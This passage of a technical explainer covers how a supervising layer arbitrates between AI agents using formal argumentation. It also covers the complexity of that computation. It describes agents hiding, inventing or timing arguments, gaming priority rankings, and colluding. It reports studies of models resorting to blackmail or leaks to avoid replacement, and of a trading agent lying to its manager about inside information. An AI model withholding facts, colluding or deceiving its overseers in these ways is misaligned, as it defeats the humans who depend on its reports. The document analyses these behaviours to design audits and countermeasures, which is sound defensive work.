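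2. **Permute the input.** Run each case in every order, or in a random sample of orders if there are more than about six recommendations. Keep the timestamps and priorities fixed. If a language model extracts the attacks, repeat each order several times to separate the effect of order from random variation.
3. **Add and remove irrelevant arguments.** Insert two contradictory claims that share no terms with the rest of the case, then an argument that attacks itself. The other verdicts should not change. Removing the additions should restore the original output exactly.
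4. **Check the final actions.** Before anything runs, a separate program should add up the resources and apply the strict rules to the whole set of approved actions, using the current state of the equipment. It should share no code with the layer, like the independent checker that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments.

Engineers should run the first three steps as tests before release and after every change to the rules. The fourth step should run on every live verdict. If it fails, the layer should block all the conflicting actions and refer them to a person. Engineers should then look for the missing strict rule and add the case to the test set.

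The tests should also count how many feasible actions the layer refuses, since a layer that refuses everything would otherwise pass. The company should log every input and change of state so that it can reproduce failures, and store a copy of the final state separately. Chen and colleagues' replay program detected all 1,332 corruptions they introduced into their logs when it had such a copy, but without one it accepted logs whose last entries were missing.

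## Agents that hide, invent or time their arguments

A consistency check cannot detect an argument that an agent never submitted. Even if the company ranks security above operations and exempts undercuts from the ranking, the operations agent can still keep the server up by hiding D. If it reveals D, the layer isolates the server.

With this ranking, D defeats C, C defeats A, and A defeats B, the same four-argument chain as in the example by Rahwan and colleagues. There, one agent holds the first and last arguments and wants the last one accepted, while two other agents each hold one of the arguments in between.

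The priority ordering affects which agents have a reason to hide something. If operations outranked security, B would win with or without D, so the operations agent could mention the repair without changing the outcome.

### Argumentation as a mechanism

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, treat such problems as mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. For example, an auctioneer doesn't know what the bidders would pay, so he has to choose rules that make honest bids worthwhile. In argumentation, an agent's private information is the set of arguments it could put forward. All the agents submit arguments at the same time, and the layer computes the grounded extension from the arguments it receives.

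A method is strategy-proof if honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others submit. This is stronger than requiring honesty to be a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's choice only has to be a best reply to what the others actually do. Strategy-proofness suits a supervising layer because agents from different vendors may know little about one another's goals.

Whether an agent gains by hiding an argument also depends on its goal. Rahwan and Larson assumed that each agent aims to have as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. By that measure, the operations agent gains nothing by hiding D, because the layer accepts one of its arguments either way (D if it reveals both, B if it hides D). The later assumption that each agent aims only to have its focal argument accepted is more realistic for recommendations, because the operations agent gains nothing from being right about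 the sensor.

### When hiding does not pay

Rahwan and colleagues give an exact condition for the grounded extension to be strategy-proof when agents can hide arguments. Let T be the set of arguments an agent holds, f its focal argument, H the arguments it hides, O whatever the other agents submit, and GE the grounded extension. For every agent and every possible H and O:

if f ∉ GE(T ∪ O), then f ∉ GE((T \ H) ∪ O)

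Under this condition, an agent that loses when it reveals everything must also lose when it hides something. The server example violates it, because B loses when the operations agent reveals everything but wins when the agent hides D.

The condition comes close to restating the definition of strategy-proofness, and Rahwan and colleagues concede that it is difficult to apply. Twenty possible arguments give about a million sets that the agents might jointly submit. A computer could check them all, but the designer would first have to list every argument and attack that could come up, and know which agent holds which. Language-model agents can write new arguments at any time, so the list would not stay complete.

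No agent gains by hiding arguments if none holds an argument with an attack path of odd length to its own focal argument. This condition is simpler, and it is sufficient but not necessary. An odd path, such as the three-step path from D to B, amounts to an indirect attack. The proof relies on the fact that a new argument can remove another from the grounded extension only by attacking it directly or indirectly. If none of an agent's arguments attacks its focal argument in either way, revealing more of them cannot harm its case.

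Rahwan and colleagues describe an agent that fails this condition as contradicting itself. That description fits a witness whose story is inconsistent better than an agent that happens to know about a repair. In practice, the condition requires that no agent know anything that could help the other side, so it is less likely to hold as agents become better informed.

An agent can fail the simpler condition and still have no reason to hide anything. Suppose the operations agent also knows that the security team set off the alert as a drill. Nothing attacks this argument, and it eliminates A, so B wins whether or not the operations agent mentions the repair.

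### When inventing does not pay

These results assume that agents can hide arguments but not make them up. Rahwan and colleagues imagine an external verifier that checks whether agents have plausible evidence for the arguments they submit, and removes any agent caught inventing them. They compare this to a court that discredits all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury.

Without a verifier, their sufficient condition also requires that no argument an agent lacks defends that agent's focal argument, directly or indirectly. The server example fails this requirement twice. D defends A, so the security agent could gain by inventing a repair. C defends B, so if the diagnostics agent had no fault report, the operations agent could gain by inventing one.

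Together, the two parts require each agent to hold every argument that could help its case and none that could hurt it. Few real systems will meet this requirement, because companies use several agents largely because each knows things the others do not. A verifier is therefore useful even if it catches only false factual claims, since it makes the second part unnecessary for those claims.

### Preferred extensions and group verdicts

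A permissive method gives agents more ways to gain. Pan, Larson and Rahwan show in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that no deterministic rule for choosing among preferred extensions can be neutral towards both agents and arguments. If arguments A and B attack each other and are otherwise alike, any fixed choice between them favors one side.

Choosing a preferred extension at random restores neutrality but gives agents a new reason to hide arguments. In one of their examples, seven agents hold eight arguments, and one of the agents holds two. Its focal argument is in one of three preferred extensions if it reveals both arguments, and in one of two if it hides the other one. Hiding raises its chance of winning from a third to a half, even though the hidden argument has no odd path to the focal one. On the payment server, if A and B are unranked, hiding D raises the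 operations agent's chance from a half to certainty.

Pan and colleagues prove that random choice is strategy-proof if no chain of attacks, whatever their directions, links an agent's focal argument to its other arguments. They call this a very strong condition. It would mean that nothing else an agent knows bears on what it recommends.

They also examine two cautious methods that return a single set. The first accepts the arguments that all the preferred extensions share. The second, the ideal extension, accepts the largest admissible set of those arguments. The sufficient conditions for honesty are the same for both as for the grounded extension, so a company that finds the grounded extension too cautious could use either one instead.

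Agents can also disagree about which arguments to accept when all the arguments are on record. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) has each agent label every argument as in, out or undecided, and studies three ways to merge the labels. The skeptical operator keeps only the labels on which everyone agrees, then withdraws any that the remaining labels cannot justify. The credulous operator keeps a label if at least one agent gives it and no one gives the opposite, then withdraws unjustified labels in the same way. The super credulous operator starts from the credulous result and adds whatever labels follow from it.

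Awad and colleagues assume that an agent prefers results closer to its own labels, and they measure closeness in eight ways. The credulous and super credulous operators are open to manipulation under all eight measures. The skeptical operator is strategy-proof under two. Under the other six, agents can gain by lying, but their lies are what Awad and colleagues call benevolent, because they never hurt another agent and always help at least one.

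In the payment server example, suppose the security agent accepts A and the operations agent accepts B, and both therefore reject the argument that no engineer is needed. They agree that the layer should call an engineer, but for different reasons. The skeptical operator cannot keep either reason, so it leaves all four arguments undecided. If the operations agent pretends to accept A, the layer isolates the server and calls the engineer. The result then differs from the operations agent's real labels on two arguments instead of four, and it matches the security agent's labels on all four.

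The result is less reassuring for a company than the name suggests, because "benevolent" refers only to the agents' preferences, and the company may have wanted the server to stay up. An operations agent that cared only about B would not tell this lie either.

### Arguments in turns

In a debate, agents can also choose when to reveal an argument. Researchers in strategic argumentation treat this as a game between a proponent and an opponent, like the games described earlier, except that each player has arguments the other cannot see. The players take turns adding one or more arguments to a common pool, and no one may withdraw an argument. Each move must leave the pool in a state that the player making it wants, and a player who cannot make such a move loses.

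Revealing more information can help or hurt an agent's case. Governatori and colleagues give small abstract examples of both, adapted here to the payment server. In one, the operations agent can defend continued service by citing the peak hour, and can add that traffic is unusually high. The security agent could use the high traffic as evidence that someone is copying data, so the operations agent does better to cite only the peak hour. In the other, the security agent can reply that the alert came from a reliable sensor, and the operations agent then wins only if it also submits the fault report.

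A player may thus have to search through many combinations of arguments. In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2016) proves that deciding whether a player has a successful move is NP-complete under the grounded extension, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from choosing a combination, because checking any single one is quick.

### Espionage, collusion and audit

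Maher considers two ways to cheat in this game. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's private arguments. In collusion, the players agree in advance who will win and then choose moves that look normal.

A player can exploit espionage fully only with a plan that wins against every possible reply. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is considerably harder than NP-complete. Collusion is easier because the players coordinate, but arranging a suitable sequence of moves is still Σᵖ₂-complete, which lies between NP-complete and PSPACE-complete in difficulty. Maher calls the grounded method resistant to corruption because cheating takes more computation than honest play. The idea comes from Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who proposed in 1989 that a voting rule might be safe if voters could not easily work out how to manipulate it.

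The 2016 model allows some suspicious play, as Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, later pointed out. His abstract example could arise in a dispute about the payment server, with these moves:

1. The security agent recommends isolation because an alert fired.
2. The operations agent replies that the sensor has a reported fault.
3. The security agent replies that engineers have repaired it.
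4. The operations agent replies that the repair failed its final test.

The operations agent wins. Now suppose the two agents have secretly agreed that the server should go offline. In the second move, the operations agent also mentions that the test equipment is out of calibration. The fault report alone is enough to defeat the case for isolation, and the extra claim makes the fourth move useless because a failed test no longer counts as evidence. The operations agent then has no useful reply and loses.

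The 2016 model's only standard was that a player may not give up while it can still make a move, and the operations agent has complied with that. Maher adds that every move must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would have achieved the player's aim. He proves that for every move with unnecessary arguments, there is a minimal move at least as good, so this requirement never puts an honest player at a disadvantage.

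Requiring the fewest possible arguments would be a mistake. A player may be able to answer two objections either with one argument that defeats both or with two separate arguments. The other side may be able to eliminate the single argument with one reply, while the two separate arguments might survive. Both moves are minimal in Maher's sense, so his standard allows either.

Even so, no standard can catch all collusion without restricting honest players. In another of Maher's examples, the opponent has two reasonable replies, one of which leads to defeat. An honest player cannot know which one, so choosing the losing reply does not prove collusion. A company with many recorded disputes could still look for patterns, such as an operations agent that chooses the losing reply much more often against one vendor's agent than against others.

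### Why hardness offers little protection

The complexity results give only limited assurance that a supervising layer is safe from manipulation, because they concern the worst case. An operations agent with two private arguments, B and D, has four combinations to choose from, and one with ten has only 1,024, which a program can test quickly. Cryptography requires problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, whereas an NP-complete problem may be hard only in rare cases that never come up in a company's disputes.

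A manipulator can often succeed without finding the best plan, simply by leaving out the one fact that obviously helps the other side. In the server example, the operations agent can safely hide D without knowing what the others will submit, because D can only hurt B, whether or not the diagnostics agent raises C.

Computational hardness would hinder honest agents and auditors too. Maher proves that checking whether a move is minimal is also hard in the worst case. In small disputes, both cheating and this check are easy because there are few sets of arguments to try. A move with three arguments, for example, has only seven smaller sets to test. The layer therefore has a better chance of detecting manipulation in small disputes, although complexity does not prevent it there.

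### Gaming the priority ordering

An agent can try to raise an argument's rank instead of hiding it. It can try to manipulate each of the legal principles of date, specificity and source in a different way.

If the layer dates recommendations by when they arrive instead of when each rule took effect, the operations agent can resubmit B to make it newer than A. The security agent can do the same with A, so whichever agent resubmits last before the deadline wins. The layer can get the correct dates from a register of the company's rules.

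The operations agent can make B look more specific by rewording its rule as "after an alert on a payment server at peak hour, keep the server in service." The new version covers only some of the cases A's rule covers, so B now wins under *lex specialis*, although neither rule was more specific before. Accepting only registered rules prevents rewording during a dispute, but a department could register the longer version in advance. Whoever approves new rules should ask what the department would recommend without the added conditions. If it would keep the server up with or without an alert, the longer rule is not a real exception.

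Claiming a higher-ranked source is harder to detect because the source may exist. The operations agent could cite a board policy that customers must be able to pay at all times. The policy doesn't mention alerts, so B also depends on a rule from the operations handbook that continued service matters more than a possible intrusion. The layer should give B the rank of the handbook, the lower-ranked of the two documents.

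Timing can also matter when the layer decides at a fixed moment. An agent that raises the fault report seconds before the deadline leaves the others no time to answer with the repair. Having all agents submit at once removes this advantage, but D makes sense only as a reply to C, so a single round is not enough. A better design is a sealed first round followed by a short reply round, in which agents may answer earlier arguments but not introduce new recommendations. A reply that arrives in the final seconds should extend the deadline once, by a fixed amount.

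An agent may also be able to choose who reviews a decision. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) assigns each argument to a perspective, such as reliability or finance. An inactive perspective's arguments stay on record, but their attacks fail and are reversed, as in Amgoud and Vesic's proposal. Before the repair, the security agent could win by keeping the diagnostics perspective out of the review. A would then defeat C, and the layer would isolate the server because of an alert from a faulty sensor.

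In the paper's own, more surprising example, an argument loses under every possible ranking as long as all the perspectives are active. Another argument from the same perspective attacks it, and the only argument that could defeat this attacker also attacks the first argument. The agent gets the first argument accepted by switching off that argument's own perspective. This removes the attack from within that perspective, and an argument from a third perspective defeats the remaining attacker.

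Sadowski and Chudziak let an institution make some perspectives mandatory. Finding a winning selection among the others is still NP-complete under the grounded extension, but with 12 optional perspectives there are only 4,096 selections to try. The company should therefore fix the reviewers for each kind of decision in advance and prevent any agent with a stake in the outcome from changing the list.

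### Experiments with language-model agents

An agent with a goal and some information that the layer lacks already has a reason to hide things. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares this to the principal-agent relationship in economics, such as that between an owner and a manager, where the principal cannot easily observe everything the agent learns. As evidence that language models act on private information, it cites a 2025 study reported by Anthropic. In at least some cases, models from every developer in the study resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behavior when this was the only way to achieve their goals or avoid replacement.

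Developers may also train agents to withhold information for good reasons. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes models trained to protect the interests of the person they represent when the other party could exploit what they reveal. It examines 100 replies from one such model, Marin-8B-Instruct, in a test of whether it leaked exploitable facts. Most replies leaked nothing, and the model usually carried on with the task rather than refusing, often by asking the other party a clarifying question. Leaks usually happened because the model explained a legitimate point in too much detail.

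A customer would want an agent that negotiates a price to withhold some information from the other side. An operations agent with similar training might withhold the repair record from the security department. A refusal would alert the supervising layer, but a helpful reply that leaves out one fact looks normal.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a trading agent, running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, that receives inside information about a merger. The agent makes the trade and plans in its private reasoning to leave the tip out of its report. When the manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it replies that it relied solely on public market data. The paper classes this as concealment by omission, but the word "solely" makes the answer false. An agent that answers in free text can easily go from hiding a fact to lying about it. This is one example from an old model,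 so it doesn't indicate how common the behavior is.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested collusion more systematically by giving groups of agents shared tasks, such as allocating software tickets or transferring hospital patients. The agents exchanged messages for several rounds and then acted, each controlling some of the decisions. Every combination of decisions had a known joint score, so the researchers could measure how much the group lost when some members pursued a goal of their own.

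In the main test, two agents also had a secret channel but were not told to misuse it. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models and found that most showed some tendency to collude. They measured collusion by the advantage the pair gained through its actions and by having a language model judge the pair's messages.

The two measures did not always agree, because agents sometimes planned in their messages to collude and then chose harmless actions. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper." An auditor who read only the messages would therefore overestimate the damage, but would miss the attempt by checking only the actions. They conclude that auditors need both measures.

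It can also be hard to distinguish collusion from teamwork. In one message from a pair that had not been told to collude, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take a cheaper one so that they don't duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues describe this language as relatively benign. A low joint score is ambiguous too, because poor coordination can cause it, just as the unnecessary argument in Maher's example could result from incompetence.

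These experiments make it plausible that an operations agent would hide D, but none of them had agents submit arguments to a formal method. A company could measure the risk directly by placing a repair record in a test environment, giving the operations agent a target for keeping the server up, and counting how often the agent fails to mention the record. Repeating the test without the target would show how many omissions are due to the target rather than oversight.

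### Countermeasures

The most effective measure is to have the agents argue only about what to do, while the layer or agents with no stake in the verdict supply the facts. An agent whose only argument is its focal argument has nothing else to hide, so the simpler condition for strategy-proofness holds. If the layer reads the maintenance log itself, for example, it records D whatever the operations agent does.

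If agents must supply facts, the company should give each record to an agent that would benefit from reporting it. The diagnostics agent might not report the repair record, because D attacks C, which that agent wants accepted. The security agent has a reason to report it. Giving several agents access to the same records is safer than relying on one, provided that they fail independently. If each of three agents omits an important fact 30% of the time, all three omit it in 2.7% of cases. The figure will be higher if they run on the same model or can communicate in private.

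The layer should also write the metadata for each argument, including its time, source and the rank of any rule it cites. Agents should supply only the content and a link to a record that the layer can open. The layer can then serve as the verifier that Rahwan and colleagues assume, at least for claims such as "engineers repaired the sensor yesterday." It cannot verify a judgement such as "an outage would do lasting damage to customer trust," and should treat it as an opinion even when an agent presents it as a fact.

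Penalties can deter the omissions that remain, but only if someone can prove them. The company should log every record each agent reads. After a dispute, an auditor can take the records an agent read but did not cite, add them to the graph as arguments, and recompute the verdict. If the verdict changes, the omission mattered. In the server example, adding D changes the verdict from keeping the server up to isolating it, and the log shows whether the operations agent had read the repair record.

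A penalty deters a calculating agent only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the agent gains by hiding the fact. If audits catch one omission in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. For software, the penalty could be a requirement that the agent's future claims be independently confirmed, or a payment by the vendor under contract. Removing the agent, as Rahwan and colleagues suggest for invented arguments, would leave no one to argue for keeping the server in service.

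Penalties should apply only to omissions that would have changed the verdict. Otherwise, the safest course for every agent would be to submit every record it has read, and the layer would have far more arguments to evaluate.

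## Computing verdicts at scale

A dispute with four arguments can grow to thousands if agents submit every record they have read, or if one layer manages hundreds of servers. Whether the layer still answers in time depends partly on how it computes a verdict, but often more on how long it takes to build the graph.

### The cost of each method

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case running time grows with input size. A problem is in P if some program always solves it in polynomial time, such as n² steps for n arguments. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may mean searching through exponentially many candidates. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. A problem is in coNP if a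 program can quickly check a proposed counterexample. One level higher are Σᵖ₂ and Πᵖ₂, where even checking a proposed solution or counterexample, respectively, can take an exponential search.

| Method | Is it in some extension? | Is it in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P (there is only one extension) |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Πᵖ₂-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
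| Propositional defeasible logic | Linear time | Linear time (there is only one set of conclusions) |
| Reiter's default logic | Σᵖ₂-complete | Πᵖ₂-complete |

Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, in *ICCMA 2023*, list the classes for Dung's methods, and Georg Gottlob established those for default logic in 1992.

The two questions about preferred extensions differ in difficulty because they require different proofs. To show that some preferred extension contains A, a program only has to find an admissible set containing A, since every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. To show that some preferred extension omits A, it has to find that extension and also confirm that no larger admissible set contains it, which requires another search. Stable extensions avoid the second search because the program only has to check that the set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside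 it.

Cautious alternatives to the grounded extension are also harder to compute. The difficulty of computing the ideal extension, which resists manipulation under the same sufficient conditions, lies between NP and the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the 2023 solver competition that Järvisalo and his co-organisers ran, the best entrant computed the ideal extension for 280 of 329 graphs.

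Defeasible logic takes much less computation than default logic because it never requires guessing an outcome. The algorithm in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* first translates priorities and defeaters into ordinary rules, which enlarges the rule set by at most a constant factor. It then removes each established premise from the rules that need it and deletes rules with a premise that has failed, until nothing more changes. In default logic, deciding what follows in every extension is coNP-hard even when the defaults are less expressive than the rules of defeasible logic.

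### Why preferred extensions multiply

The grounded extension is fast to compute because the layer never revises a label. For each argument, a program keeps a count of the attackers it has not yet rejected and accepts the argument when the count reaches zero. Each attack takes a fixed amount of work, so a graph with 1,000 arguments and 10,000 attacks takes some tens of thousands of elementary steps, which a laptop completes in well under a second.

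Suppose instead that the company has 20 payment servers, each with its own unranked conflict between A and B. Each conflict doubles the number of preferred extensions, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A program that lists them all would soon become too slow to be useful as the company bought more servers.

If the 20 conflicts are independent, the layer can look at each one separately, however many extensions there are. The problem becomes hard when arguments connect the conflicts, such as "at least one of servers 3, 8 and 15 must stay up." With enough of these conditions, each conflict acts like a variable that can be true or false, and finding an extension that meets every condition may require trying a large share of the combinations.

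A good priority ordering makes verdicts much easier to compute. If the company ranks all the arguments without ties and applies the ranking to every attack, the surviving attacks run from higher-ranked arguments to lower-ranked ones. The graph then has no cycles, so the grounded and preferred methods agree and the faster grounded computation is enough. If undercuts are exempt from priorities, as seems best for other reasons, cycles can occur, but each must contain an undercut.

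### Building the graph

These figures apply only once the layer has a graph or a set of rules. Comparing every pair of n recommendations takes n(n−1)/2 checks, which is 4,950 for 100 recommendations and 499,500 for 1,000, or twice as many if the layer checks each direction separately. If a language model takes one second per check and the layer runs 100 checks at a time, building the graph takes about 50 seconds for 100 recommendations and 83 minutes for 1,000. A layer that uses the grounded extension therefore spends almost all its time building the graph.

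The simplest way to reduce the number of checks is to compare only recommendations that concern the same thing, as the Open RAN software does when it groups requests by cell and parameter. If 1,000 recommendations are spread evenly over 50 servers, each server has 190 pairs, so the total falls from 499,500 checks to 9,500. The layer would miss conflicts between servers, so anything the servers share, such as a power supply or a backup link, needs its own group. For limits on memory or power, it is better to add up the requests than to compare them. Checking 1,000 recommendations in threes would take about 166 million comparisons, while totaling their memory requests takes 1,000 additions.

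In structured argumentation, the number of arguments in the graph can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 20 steps and the company has two alternative rules for each step. Each argument uses one rule per step, so 40 rules produce 2²⁰ arguments for the final conclusion. Defeasible logic avoids this growth because it records one verdict for each statement, however many ways there are to support it.

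Solvers for structured argumentation can also avoid building the graph. The 2023 competition included assumption-based argumentation, a relative of ASPIC+ in which every attack targets an assumption. ASPforABA, which works directly on sets of assumptions without constructing arguments, solved 381 of 400 problems that asked whether some extension supports a statement. AcbAr, which first translates the rules into a graph of limited size, solved 221 in the same time. The two programs differ in other ways, and the organisers generated all the rule sets at random, but ASPforABA's lead was similar on every task. A layer that already has formal rules probably should not turn them into a graph unless someone needs to read the graph.

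### What solvers manage now

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests programs for these problems every two years. It leaves out the grounded extension, which is too easy to compute. In 2023, programs in the main track had 1,200 seconds on a single processor core for each of 329 graphs. The smallest graph had 100 arguments and the largest had 2.5 million. The questions were about randomly chosen arguments, excluding those that attack themselves or have no attackers.

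*Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) presents the 2025 results, with the same time limit and 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments. It reports average scores instead of the number of graphs solved, but each failure counts as 2,400 seconds, so the maximum number of failures can be calculated from the average. The winner on the first question in the table below averaged 88.2 seconds, so it failed on at most 11 graphs.

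| Question | Best solver, 2023 | Best solver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In some preferred extension? | 312 of 329 (95%) | At least 311 of 322 (97%) |
| In every preferred extension? | 299 of 329 (91%) | At least 305 of 322 (95%) |
| In some stable extension? | 313 of 329 (95%) | At least 313 of 322 (97%) |
| In every stable extension? | 303 of 329 (92%) | At least 309 of 322 (96%) |

The shares show that problems that are very hard in the worst case are usually solvable in practice. They are not strictly comparable, because the graphs differed and the 2025 solvers had twice as much memory. Most of the leading programs translate the graph into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. Decades of engineering have made SAT solvers very good at skipping combinations that cannot work. In 2023, the two solvers that ran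 on several cores did at best slightly better than the rest.

The number of arguments is a poor guide to difficulty. For both questions about preferred extensions, at least one solver in 2023 handled every graph in a family with up to 89,425 arguments and millions of attacks. Yet every solver failed on most of the 13 tasks for three random graphs, each with about 400 arguments and between 6,800 and 24,236 attacks. A company therefore cannot guarantee an answer under the preferred method by limiting the graph to a few hundred arguments.

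Real disputes may be easier to solve than the competition's graphs, many of which are randomly generated or designed to be difficult. In 2025, the organisers added structured problems from a generator modelled on a real application, and these were computationally easy for the competition's tasks. This evidence comes from only one application, and Järvisalo and colleagues have asked researchers to submit more problems from practice.

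Solvers also return wrong answers. In 2023, the organisers found errors in several programs by testing them on small random graphs, and they disqualified one from the structured track because its errors remained. ICCMA's *Results and Data*, the page with the final 2025 scores, marks erroneous outputs from another solver. A company can guard against some of these errors by requiring evidence. If a solver reports that some preferred extension contains A, it can supply an admissible set containing A, which a few lines of separate code can check. If it reports that every preferred extension contains A, there is generally no short proof, so the layer should compare answers from two solvers before acting.

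### Updating and splitting

When D arrives, the layer should not have to recompute the verdict on last night's backup. Under the grounded and preferred methods, the verdict on an argument depends only on arguments from which a path of attacks leads to it. D attacks C, C attacks A, and A attacks B, so D can change the verdicts on those three arguments but no other existing ones. The stable method doesn't guarantee this, because a new odd cycle anywhere can remove every extension. Adding the thousandth recommendation also takes only 999 comparisons, instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair again.

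Reusing earlier computation does not always save time. The 2023 competition had a track in which solvers answered 16 questions about a graph, received 32 additions or deletions, and repeated this for 64 rounds within 1,200 seconds. The winner, Crustabri, keeps its SAT solver running and switches parts of the formula on and off. But two versions of µ-toksia also competed, and the one that rebuilt the formula from scratch in every round scored better on all three tasks than the one that reused it. In 2025, the two solvers in this track gave different answers on one instance, so at least one of them was wrong. For the grounded extension, recomputing everything is usually fast enough and makes such errors less likely.

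Splitting the graph into strongly connected components helps more reliably. Within such a component, a path of attacks leads from each argument to every other. In the server example, A and B form one component, while C and D are each separate components. The layer can evaluate D first, then C, then the pair, searching only one component at a time. If the largest component has 12 arguments, the layer has at most 4,096 combinations to try there, even if the whole graph has thousands of arguments. The choices in one component still affect those downstream, so answering a question about every preferred extension can still take a long time if many components have unresolved conflicts.

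A large component may still be easy to solve if it resembles a tree. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a graph of n arguments that are all connected to one another has treewidth n−1. Fichte, Hecher and Meier (2018), in *Counting Complexity for Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation*, analyse algorithms that divide a graph into overlapping pieces and work through them in order. For a graph of treewidth k, deciding whether some admissible set contains an argument takes time proportional to 4ᵏ × k × the number of pieces. The factor 4ᵏ is 1,024 at treewidth 5 but about 1.1 trillion at treewidth 20, so the method suits long, thin disputes but not those in which every argument attacks all the others.

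They also adapt these algorithms to count extensions separately only when they differ on selected arguments. A company could use this to show the person on duty how many different sets of actions the preferred extensions recommend, ignoring differences about sensors and repairs. However, the running time for preferred extensions grows triple-exponentially with treewidth.

### Approximate answers

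A layer that has seconds rather than minutes can use an approximation. The grounded extension is a good approximation for checking whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension. Every preferred extension contains the grounded extension, so the only possible error is to miss an argument that all the preferred extensions share.

HARPER++, an entrant in the competition's approximate track, works this way. In 2023 it had 60 seconds per graph. The correct answer was known for 303 of the questions about whether an argument was in every preferred extension, and HARPER++ got 300 of them right. That score makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since the answer was "no" in 271 cases and a program that always said "no" would have scored 89%. But HARPER++ found 29 of the 32 arguments that were in every preferred extension, and it never accepted an argument that wasn't. In 2025 it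 got 304 of 322 right, two fewer than the winner.

The same shortcut is dangerous when the question is whether some preferred extension contains an argument. HARPER++ accepts any argument that the grounded extension does not attack, and in 2023 it wrongly accepted 94 of the 161 arguments that no preferred extension contained. Another program, fargo-limited, searches for an admissible set but stops at a certain depth. It wrongly accepted no arguments on this question and found 129 of the 153 it should have accepted. For a layer that acts on what it accepts, wrongly rejecting an argument is usually better than wrongly accepting one.

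### Defeasible reasoning over large data

The linear-time result for defeasible logic covers only rules without variables. A company would rather write "if a server has an alert, isolate it" once than repeat it for 10,000 servers. Software can expand such a rule into one copy per server, but the number of copies grows much faster for rules with more variables.

The problem is worst when the software has to show that something cannot be proved. Suppose a server counts as exposed if it shares a password with some other server that has an intruder. The software can prove that a server is exposed by finding one such other server, but to show that this cannot be proved, it must rule out every other server. Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues calculate in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) that with 100,000 named items and three variables like "some other server", a single negative conclusion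 requires 10¹⁵ copies of the rule. The work is also hard to divide among machines, since one conclusion may need 100,000 copies and another 10 billion.

They therefore designed a new logic that uses only positive conclusions. It runs on many machines in two passes. The first finds every rule whose premises hold. The second gathers all the rules for and against each conclusion on one machine, which applies the priorities. In their experiments, this handled up to 1 billion facts in a real-world case. The worst case is still exponential for rules with variables. Because the logic is new, a company should also check that it gives the same verdicts as the old one on the company's own test cases. Few supervising layers will need a billion facts to decide about a server, but one that reads security logs directly might.

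### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Many results about how much time a problem takes assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case for n variables.

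In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it independently, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input.

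In argumentation, the failure of the hypothesis mainly affects lower bounds like those of Fichte and colleagues. Assuming the hypothesis, they had shown that the running time of any algorithm for acceptance in some stable or admissible set must grow at least exponentially with treewidth, and that their algorithms for counting restricted extensions leave little room for improvement. These results no longer rule out faster algorithms. The lower bounds could still be true, as Fortnow points out for such consequences in general, but someone would have to prove them in another way.

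The complexity classes in the table at the start of this section do not depend on the hypothesis. Acceptance under the preferred method is still NP-complete, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. The new algorithm does not speed up every NP problem, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Whether argumentation problems benefit depends on how compactly they can be translated.

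OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for working systems, and existing SAT solvers remain the practical choice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version with the best running time tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

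### A rule for fixed deadlines

A layer that must answer within a fixed time should compute the grounded extension first and treat anything more ambitious as optional. For the payment server, with a deadline of perhaps 30 seconds, the steps could be:

1. Compare the high-stakes recommendations with everything else first, and stop comparing when about two-thirds of the time has gone.
2. Compute the grounded extension.
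3. Spend the remaining time on recommendations that are still undecided, for instance by checking whether every preferred extension supports calling an engineer.
4. At the deadline, carry out what the layer has accepted. For everything else, apply a default that the company chose in advance and notify a person.

A timeout in the third step must count as undecided, not as a rejection. The company should also choose the default for each type of action separately, because leaving things as they are would always favor B.

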